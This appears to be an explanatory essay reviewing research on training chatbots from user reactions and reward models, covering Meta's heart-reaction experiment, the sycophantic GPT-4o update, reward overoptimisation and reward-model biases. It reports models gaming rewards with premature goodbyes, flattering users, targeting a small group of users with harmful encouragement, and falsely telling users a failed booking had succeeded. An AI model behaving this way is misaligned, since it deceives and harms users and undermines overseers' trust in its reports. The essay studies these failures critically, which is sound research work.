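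X could test this fairly directly. Its system also writes notes with Grok 4.20, which has not had the extra training, and may submit a note from each model on a random 10% of posts. The two models now get different prompts, and both sets of notes must pass the same filters. X could instead give them the same prompt and compare the drafts before filtering. If both models started from the same version of Grok, any difference in tone, sources or choice of claims would be much better evidence of what CN Grok learned from the ratings.

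## A chatbot trained on heart reactions

Meta ran a test much like this on its chatbot, Meta AI, using heart reactions instead of ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict which of the chatbot's messages would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight P[Love] had, and compared them on real users.

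### Why Meta chose hearts

Users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues chose them anyway, because Meta has enough users to collect plenty, hearts are easy to interpret, and they correlate with retention (whether a user is still active 8 to 14 days after first trying the chatbot). In a regression that controlled for how heavily people used the chatbot on their first day, users whose share of hearted messages was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% for the same increase in thumbs-up.

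So a heart is a proxy for coming back, and coming back is a proxy for satisfaction. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim to optimise satisfaction itself. But the link to retention is weak support for training on hearts. The version trained hardest for hearts raised the share of messages that received one from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if the association in the regression were entirely causal, that increase would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02%. More likely, people who enjoy the chatbot both give hearts and come back, so getting more hearts without making the chatbot more enjoyable might not help retention at all. The paper's table of results for the three versions doesn't include retention.

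The researchers built P[Love] by fine-tuning a small version of Meta's Llama 3 language model on a million messages, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation. They oversampled hearted messages so that these made up 10% of the examples. On 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] had an AUC of 0.85.

A message without a heart counts as a negative example, although the user may have liked it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write the chance of a reaction as a product:

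chance of a reaction = chance that the user likes the response × chance that they react to that kind of response

Suppose users like 80% of factual answers and give a heart to one in 1,000 of those they like. They like 60% of farewells and give a heart to one in 200 of those. Farewells then get hearts 0.3% of the time and factual answers 0.08%, so a perfect predictor of hearts would score farewells almost four times as high, although users like a smaller share of them.

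Wang and colleagues propose estimating the two factors separately. But the data contain only the product of the two, so many pairs of estimates fit equally well, and the proof that the method is unbiased assumes it has found the right pair. They tested the method on public datasets with simulated reactions.

### What the live test found

Each version of the chatbot started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For each training prompt, it wrote four responses and learned from the one with the highest score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In that score, a helpfulness reward model trained on annotators' choices had a weight of 0.7, and a safety reward model had a weight of 0.3. The versions differed only in the weight given to P[Love].

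| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts from users, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

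The heart-trained versions changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where they had also been most common in the training data. Response length hardly changed. In an earlier check, P[Love] scores had little correlation with length (0.10), so the chatbot had little length bias to inherit.

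In a million messages, the baseline would get about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the gain over the baseline is 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate version and 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive one. These intervals are too narrow because they are calculated as if every message were independent, when one user can give many hearts. The evidence for the moderate version's gain is therefore weak.

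Counting hearts per message also has a problem. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a chatbot can improve its average score by changing what users ask next, without answering any given prompt better. Ending conversations early could also raise the score. If conversations became 22% shorter and each still got the same number of hearts, the rate per message would rise by 28%. The paper doesn't report how long conversations lasted, so some of the gain may have come from shorter conversations.

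The paper reports drops in helpfulness of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. The gap between scores is easier to interpret. Under the usual logistic formula, a gap of 0.07 means annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 about 56%.

This loss may have come from adding a third reward of any kind, rather than from the hearts. Han and colleagues note that a third reward leaves less room to improve on the other two. They could separate the two effects by training another version at the same weight, with a reward model fitted to randomly shuffled hearts.

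### How farewells became a habit

Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. P[Love] gave many farewells high scores, and the heart-trained chatbots then said "bye" more often. Both chatbots also asked about half as many follow-up questions, such as whether the user needed anything else. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version sometimes answered every message with a goodbye.

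The three versions had the same starting weights and the same other rewards, so the extra goodbyes were clearly inherited. Training also seems to have amplified them. If "bye" was as common in the training data as in the baseline's responses, it appeared in about 1.4% of the messages that got hearts (twice 0.72%). The aggressive version used it in 2.8% of its messages, about twice the rate in the messages it was meant to imitate.

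Picking the best of four responses can produce this kind of growth quickly. If 0.72% of responses contain "bye" and such a response always wins, the share among the winners can reach

1 − (1 − 0.0072)⁴ ≈ 2.8%

after a single round. The match with the measured figure is a coincidence, since the real training had many rounds and a goodbye didn't always win. But it shows how a modest preference in the scores can become a strong habit.

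The word "bye" itself contributed little to the extra hearts. Even if every additional "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, the word would account for about 2 points of the 28-percentage-point increase. Farewells without the word would add to this, but most of the increase probably came from the warmer tone.

It is also doubtful that the goodbyes caused the hearts. A satisfied user who is leaving prompts a farewell and may give a heart at the same moment. P[Love] received the conversation so far as input, so it could have learned that a farewell is only appropriate at the end. But earlier chatbots presumably seldom said goodbye too soon, so there would have been few examples of users giving no heart to an early farewell.

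The researchers found no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, meaning it did not raise its score in ways that defeat the purpose of the reward. That seems generous, since it said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline and asked half as many follow-up questions. The lower weight mainly seems to have made the habit less noticeable. The researchers suggest, but have not yet tried, rewarding hearts only when a response also scores well on helpfulness, which might allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

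### Refusals and facts

P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because users rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Han and colleagues tried to filter examples that rewarded unsafe behaviour out of its training data with a small safety classifier, but this helped only slightly. They don't explain why. It may be because removing bad examples doesn't add hearts to good refusals.

In the end they left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward. This limited the problem, but safety violations still rose by more than a percentage point in both heart-trained versions.

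P[Love] was also poor at telling factual responses from false ones. Users gave hearts to factual answers only when they believed them, and a confident false answer can look just as convincing. The researchers concluded that P[Love] was probably useful only for tone and style.

### Predicting hearts and optimising for them

Before training anything on P[Love], the researchers tested how well it predicted users' heart reactions. They took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, and calculated each one's average P[Love] score on 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured when it tried those versions on users. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still strong.

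P[Love] still predicted hearts fairly well after the chatbot was trained to raise it. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% in the two heart-trained versions, and actual hearts rose by 10% and 28%. The link between hearts and good conversation was weaker. A chatbot that gets more hearts without being trained for them is probably better in other ways too, but training for hearts rewards anything that attracts them, including cheerful, pointless goodbyes.

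Heavier optimisation can also break the prediction itself. Write the score as s = h + e, where h is a response's true appeal to people who give hearts and e is the predictor's error. If the two are independent, the correlation between s and h is

√[Var(h) / (Var(h) + Var(e))]

Suppose that ten chatbots differ a lot in appeal, with Var(h) = 9 and Var(e) = 1. The correlation is then √0.9, or 0.95. Four responses by one chatbot to the same prompt are much more alike, so suppose that both variances are 1 for these. If the values are normally distributed, picking the highest-scoring response raises error as much as appeal, on average. A predictor that is excellent for comparing chatbots can therefore be mediocre for choosing between responses, which is what training uses it for.

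Meta saw a failure of this kind in a different product, which lets people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the product's model. The main reward model was trained on annotators' choices, not user reactions. On users' conversations, it scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. Yet engagement fell by 2.9% among people who used the characters. The team now aims to keep the win rate on the reward model below 65%.

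Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict hearts, thumbs-up and whether a user would continue the conversation, but concluded that these models were unsuitable for direct optimisation. Thumbs-up also clustered at the ends of conversations, where flattery and good wishes are common. Users tended to skip clarifying questions and reward the final answer, so the predictor scored long answers above questions that might have led to better answers. Its scores also depended too much on whether the user had seemed happy earlier in the conversation. In the end, the team used predicted thumbs-up and continuation only to help rank responses for fine-tuning, which is a much weaker form of optimisation.

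One of their experiments suggests that some habits don't come from the reward model at all. They removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The reward model could still have favoured cheerful wording that tends to come with emojis, so it may have contributed to the increase.

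### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with changes involving the chatbot's memory and more recent data, weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

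Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give the thumbs a larger role. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, and report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Nobody has published a version of the update trained without the thumbs, so we don't know how much of the effect they caused.

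The episode also casts doubt on retention as a safeguard. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in a trial before the release, users preferred the new version's answers and more of them returned every day. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results with users. The sycophantic version would have looked like an improvement by Meta's criterion for choosing hearts.

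Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a related pattern in more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Users gave a higher than average share of thumbs-up to conversations that could give them false beliefs, or in which they handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. The share was still above average where a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where users had acted on Claude's judgements or scripts. Users in this last group often expressed regret. People can therefore give a thumbs-up to a conversation that harmed them if they haven't noticed the harm. However, the ratings cover whole conversations and don't show how the same people would have rated a better response.

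### Manipulating the few who reward it

An average over all users can hide what happens to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, without a reward model. Each round of training made the models more likely to produce responses like those that got a thumbs-up and less likely to produce responses like those that got a thumbs-down.

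In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a minority gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint. The model did not differ from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

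In another setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed and users could not see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began talking users out of booking. Like Meta's filter, this removed the worst examples but left the incentive in place. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

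The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would. It does show that a model can learn to identify such users during training if they exist. Meta's chatbot might be able to do something similar, because P[Love] scores each response together with up to ten earlier turns, which can reveal a lot about a user. Meta's test compared types of conversation, and a change affecting 2% of users could easily go unnoticed within each type.

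### The case for learning from users

Han and colleagues used heart reactions instead of annotators' choices because annotators aren't users. Annotators follow researchers' guidelines and judge conversations in which they have no stake. Their choices are also biased, including towards long and agreeable answers, and annotators disagree a lot about what is engaging. When Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on annotators' choices, it matched a randomly picked annotator only about 60% of the time, rising to about 71% on pairs where all three annotators agreed.

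One advantage of annotators, Williams and colleagues point out, is that the chatbot usually has no information about the one who will judge it, so it can't tailor its manipulation to that person. OpenAI still describes thumbs data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Other user signals may be better than hearts. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that mouse movements and similar signals made reward models much better at predicting people's preferences. These signals don't depend on a user deciding to react. The study was small, though, with 695 pairs of responses.

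A signal can also measure whether the chatbot's work was useful. In 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, described training its model on live use. The model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Keeping an edit is much better evidence that users got what they wanted than reacting to a farewell message with a heart.

Cursor also found reward hacking to be a particular problem with this kind of training. According to a summary on daily.dev, its model learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, while Meta's chatbot had stopped asking questions. Users tend to give hearts when a conversation ends, but a coding assistant can avoid a bad mark by delaying an edit.

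## Reward models copied into other models

Most reward models learn from raters' choices between two answers, though Meta's P[Love] learned from reactions to single messages. Another model, which may be a smaller reward model or the policy that answers users, then learns from the reward model's scores. Each of these two steps can pass on the raters' biases and add errors that the raters never made.

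### From comparisons to scores

The logistic formula that most reward models use to turn score gaps into probabilities is known as the Bradley-Terry model, and dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 points to every answer to a question leaves the probabilities the same.

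In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured which features of an answer this step teaches a reward model to favour. They compared two versions of a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Both had trained on the same three datasets, and the second had also trained on 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic collected to make chatbots more helpful and harmless. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each answer for 19 features. Two were intended (helpfulness and harmlessness), and the other 17 included eloquence and positive tone. A regression then estimated how many points each feature added to the score when the prompt and the other features stayed the same.

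Being harmless lowered an answer's score by 0.85 points in the first version and raised it by 2.09 in the second. The first version had not been trained on Anthropic's comparisons, so this is good evidence that the second inherited its preference for harmless answers from them. Eloquence raised an answer's score by 1.40 points before that training and by 0.81 after, so the preference for eloquent answers must have come from the earlier datasets or the starting weights, and Anthropic's comparisons weakened it.

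The second version still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs, down from 43% for the first. Revel and colleagues call this "alignment resistance", but it isn't necessarily a fault. If raters split 73 to 27 on a pair, even a perfect reward model won't match 27% of the recorded choices. The answers in many of the pairs were also hard to tell apart, and GPT-4 Turbo showed no preference on helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs.

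The reward model was somewhat sensitive to tone. Another language model reworded a random 1% of the pairs. Among those whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same, the reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive an answer sounded had a statistically significant effect, raising the odds of a new disagreement by 12–13%. All these results depend on labels from a language model, some of which changed when a different model did the labelling.

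### Copying one reward model into another

Measuring a reward model's errors is hard because it takes many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this problem by replacing the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, and treating its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels.

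Next, they optimised a policy against each proxy in one of two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself to raise the proxy's score. As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising but the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation.

The curves they fitted are

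best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The distance d measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the original one, and is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them. For best-of-n, that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. With α = 1 and β = 0.25 (chosen for easy arithmetic), the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. The gold score returns to its starting value at d = 4.

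Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

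The gold model's labels had no noise and, by definition, no mistakes, so the fall in the gold score comes entirely from the proxy's errors in copying them. Random error alone could not explain the fall, because with independent, normally distributed errors like those in the P[Love] example, picking higher scores still raises true quality on average, only more slowly than the scores rise. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

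More data reduces these errors slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold score a policy reached grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or √M clearly did not fit. The pattern held when random noise flipped a third of the labels.

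*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also notes that the main limit of this set-up is that it leaves out any mismatch between raters' labels and what people really want. If the gold model scores flattering answers too highly, a proxy that learns to do the same counts as a good copy, and a policy that flatters users counts as an improvement. The experiments therefore measure the errors copying adds but not the biases it preserves. Researchers could measure both by adding a known bonus to the gold model's scores, such as 0.2 points for agreeing with the user, and checking how much of it each proxy learns.

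The gold model may also be easier to copy than people are. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. The larger size makes the test more realistic, but the gold model is still a neural network, like the proxies.

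### Copying a reward model into a policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It treats the policy as if it contained a reward model, with the score

k log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model, and k sets how strongly training discourages moving away from that model. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits them to the raters' choices.

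*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) explains why training a language model directly on preference pairs can go wrong. Most pairs of answers are compared only once. If A beat B once and neither appears in another pair, the best fit is a 100% chance that A wins, which requires an infinite gap between their scores. Training can widen the gap by pushing B's probability towards zero, and it can make A less likely too, as long as B's probability falls by a larger factor. If both answers start at 10%, and A falls to 1% while B falls to 0.001%, the loss improves even though the model gives the preferred answer a tenth as often. The lost probability can go to answers that no rater saw.

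Their alternative is to train a reward model first and then distil it into the policy. For each pair of answers, the loss is

[r(A) − r(B) − k log(π(A)/π₀(A)) + k log(π(B)/π₀(B))]²

This loss is again a squared error, applied to the gap between two scores. Suppose A scores 2, B scores 1 and k is 0.5. The loss is zero when the ratio of A's probability to B's is e² ≈ 7.4 times what it was in the starting model. This target is finite, so training can stop raising the ratio once it gets there. The reward model has also learned from many comparisons, so its score for A doesn't depend on a single rater's choice.

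If the training pairs cover every possible answer, the policy with the lowest loss is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/k)

which is also the ideal result of reinforcement learning with the same reward model and the same penalty. The formula shows how a small bias in the scores can become a large one in the policy. Suppose the reward model gives a bonus of 0.2 points to answers that flatter the user. Between two otherwise equal answers, it predicts that the flattering one wins 55% of the time. With k = 0.1, the odds of a flattering answer rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. If 10% of the starting model's answers were flattering, and the rest of the score is unrelated to flattery, the share rises to 45%. The policy can match the reward model's score gaps perfectly and still be far more biased than the raters, because the exponential turns small gaps in score into large differences in probability.

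A single reward model may also be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues extend the method to a set of reward models. Each one scores how much better the policy's answers are than the starting model's, and training maximises the lowest of these improvements, minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A policy then can't get a high score by exploiting a quirk of one reward model if another scores the result badly.

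They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. An "oracle" reward model, trained on human comparisons, relabelled the data and judged the results. They then selected training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The family consisted of five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different preference for length. When at least half of the comparisons favoured the shorter summary, all the distillation methods beat DPO, and the family generally did best. When the training data strongly favoured longer summaries, distilling a single reward model worked best. On a separate dataset with no added bias, the family only slightly outperformed DPO, winning 49.7% of direct comparisons and losing 46.9%.

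The family worked well here because the researchers knew that length was the problem and built members that rewarded different lengths. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy often ended up closest to a member that favoured long ones. Using reward models saved at different points in a single training run gave no improvement, which fits the idea that the members need to make different mistakes but doesn't prove it.

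A bias that every member shares passes straight through. Write each member's estimate of the policy's improvement as Aᵢ + B, where B comes from the shared bias. The lowest estimate is then

min(Aᵢ + B) = min(Aᵢ) + B

so the policy gets the full benefit of the bias whichever member scores it lowest. If raters like to see their own opinions confirmed, five reward models trained on different samples of their choices will probably all learn this. The guarantee behind the method only holds if the family includes a good approximation of what people want. The experiments did not test a bias shared by all the members, and the oracle itself favoured longer summaries, so they also could not show whether that preference was a mistake.

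### Biases in current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models. Four are recent and close to the best available, and the fifth is an older one from OpenAssistant. All five had several biases:

| Bias | What the tests found | Effect of a linear correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | The older model favours long answers; several newer ones penalise them | Smaller gap between long and short |
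| Overconfidence | Accuracy falls by 22.6% on average when the correct answer sounds unsure | Smaller penalty for sounding unsure |
| Answer order | Results vary by 2–28% with the position of the correct answer | Less variation in three of the five |
| Agreement with the user | After a wrong suggestion, 24–63% of scores favour the wrong answer | Also reduces helpful agreement |
| Style of a particular language model | Correlation with the score of about 0.1 on average, and 0.2–0.4 for some language models | Classed as resistant |

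The linear correction works inside the reward model. Just before the final score, the network represents the answer as a vector h. To find the direction that represents length, the researchers subtract the average vector of short correct answers from that of long correct answers and rescale the result to length 1. Calling this direction p, they replace h with

h − (p · h)p

which removes the part of h that lies along p. If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The network then computes the score as usual. On a standard test of reward models, average accuracy was 70.1% without the correction and 69.3% with the one for length, so it did little damage.

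This works for length because one direction captures most of the bias. Agreement is harder to correct because a reward model should favour agreeing with a user who is right. Fein and colleagues used only questions that the reward model got right when the user suggested no answer. AllenAI's model favoured the correct answer 99.6% of the time when the user suggested it, but when the user suggested a wrong answer, it favoured the wrong one 58% of the time. A correction that separates these two cases would need information about whether the user is right, which a single direction for "agrees with the user" doesn't contain.

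The test for style was whether a text gets a higher or lower score when it is unusually typical of one language model compared with others. The effect is weak on average, explaining about 1% of the variation in how answers rank, but it explains 4–16% for some language models. A simple correction probably won't remove it, because style is mixed up with content and its effect depends on the prompt.

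The study measures biases in finished reward models and doesn't trace where they came from. Some may have come from the raters and others from the starting model. The newer models' penalty for long answers probably came from their developers, who had curated the training data to remove a preference for length. They seem to have overcorrected, since some of these models score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

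This supports a common reply to complaints about length bias, that the preference for longer answers is partly justified because they often contain more useful information. Fein and colleagues cite Hu et al. (2025), who attribute the preference to how desirable an answer is and how much information it contains. Correcting for the whole preference will therefore remove some of the reward for being informative.

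The reply is right about raters, but it doesn't excuse the errors in this test. The researchers had a language model pad correct solutions to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The padded solutions were still correct, so the extra length alone should not decide whether they beat wrong ones, but it affected the choice in all five reward models, in one direction or the other. Open-ended questions have no correct answer to check against, so it is much harder to say how much of the preference for length is justified.

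### When optimisation increases agreement

The formula for the ideal policy also gives a condition for when training makes a chatbot more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive it by splitting the possible answers to a question into those that agree with the false belief and those that correct it. In the notation above, their result amounts to

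new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of e^(r/k) among agreeing answers) / (average of e^(r/k) among corrections)

where the averages use the starting model's probabilities. Agreement increases exactly when the fraction is above 1. If optimisation is weak, this simplifies to whether agreeing answers score higher on average. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, there is little for moderate training to amplify.

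They then trace the scores back to the raters. With a reward model that fits the raters' preferences exactly, the average score gap equals the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction. This isn't the same as agreement winning most comparisons. Suppose a question has one agreeing answer and ten equally likely corrections. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time against nine of the corrections, but only 5% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. The average log-odds are

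(9 × 0.20 − 2.94)/10 ≈ −0.11

so corrections score higher on average, and weak optimisation reduces agreement even though agreement narrowly wins nine of the ten match-ups. Raters who strongly reward a really good correction can thus outweigh a widespread mild preference for being agreed with.

To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions.

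This average predicted the effect of optimisation. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on questions where agreement scored higher and less common on the others. The answers used to measure the gap came from a different language model than the one being optimised, so the prediction carried over between models. The policy was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

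These experiments are good evidence that a tilt in the reward model passes to the policy and grows there. They are much weaker evidence that the tilt came from the raters, because they tested finished reward models and did not measure the raters' choices. Support for that claim comes mostly from the theory.

Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps such agreement from rising above its original level, but haven't yet tested it in training. The penalty also depends on detecting such agreement reliably, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

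### When correcting one bias strengthens another

A penalty for one bias can also make a different one worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small Llama chatbot against one of the reward models from the previous study, subtracting points for every token in the answer. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels, including zero:

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
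| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. They argue that removing the reward for one feature redirects optimisation to correlated features. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher.

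The experiment clearly shows that the penalty had harmful side effects, but the explanation is less certain. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, which seems too little to account for a 15-point drop in accuracy. Some of the drop may have come from the shorter answers, for example if the chatbot had less room to work out the answer. A useful control would shorten the answers by the same amount without a reward model.

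Length is also linked to agreement. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were on average 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore encourage endorsement, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

Substitution is easy to miss because developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, while the policy later produces different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if it is calculated using the true quality of every answer. In their proof, changing only the policy's starting point turns a success into a failure, while the reward model, the correction and the test set stay the same.

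A length correction by Huang et al. cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04 across all questions together. But among answers to the same question, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before. The second comparison is the one that matters for best-of-n sampling, which chooses between answers to the same question. The linear correction from *One Bias After Another* did better in the same kind of test, improving results for four of the five reward models.

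They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. They recommend optimising at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward model, then measuring correctness along with changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. This test would have detected the chatbot's overconfidence, but it could still miss a shift towards a feature it doesn't measure, such as the style of a particular language model.

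## The same preferences learned by different starting models

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model already trained on vast amounts of text, adding a layer that outputs a score, and training it on raters' choices. A bias in the reward model, such as one towards length or agreement, could therefore come from the raters or from the language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, separated the two by training different starting models on the same choices. ("Inherit" in the title refers to starting weights, not to a teacher.) The resulting reward models had different values, which the choices alone can't explain.

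### Scoring every one-word answer

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, called exhaustive token search. A reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a piece of one. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and Google's Gemma 2 has about 256,000. Because the search covers the whole vocabulary, it always finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers.

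Two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data but built on different starting models. The one built on Gemma scored variants of "love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest.

That result comes from only one pair. Across ten reward models, whether two models shared a starting model explained about a quarter of the variation in how similarly they ranked the tokens. Their positions on RewardBench, the leaderboard they came from, explained much more. After controlling for those positions, the effect of the starting model was small and no longer clearly significant (p < 0.10). The two influences are hard to separate because the three highest-placed of the ten were all large Gemma-based models.

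The 2026 study measured values more systematically, using lists of words that psychologists had validated for two broad concerns. These were agency, which covers individual goals ("success", "freedom", "ability"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest or best thing and half about the worst, and compared how highly each reward model ranked the words on each list.

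### Agency for Llama, communion for Gemma

The study used ten reward models from RewardBench, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. When the question asked for the greatest thing, the Llama group ranked agency words higher than the Gemma group did, and the Gemma group ranked communion words higher. The average ranks differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks were normally distributed, a random rank from the group with the higher average would be higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a lot.

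The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. If a Llama-based model gave words like "success" high scores in any context, it would have ranked them higher as answers to this question too.

A second set of lists, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. The Gemma group ranked words about care higher as answers to "greatest" and lower as answers to "worst", as expected if it valued care more. But it ranked words about authority, loyalty and sanctity higher under both questions. Those differences may come more from the words themselves than from values.

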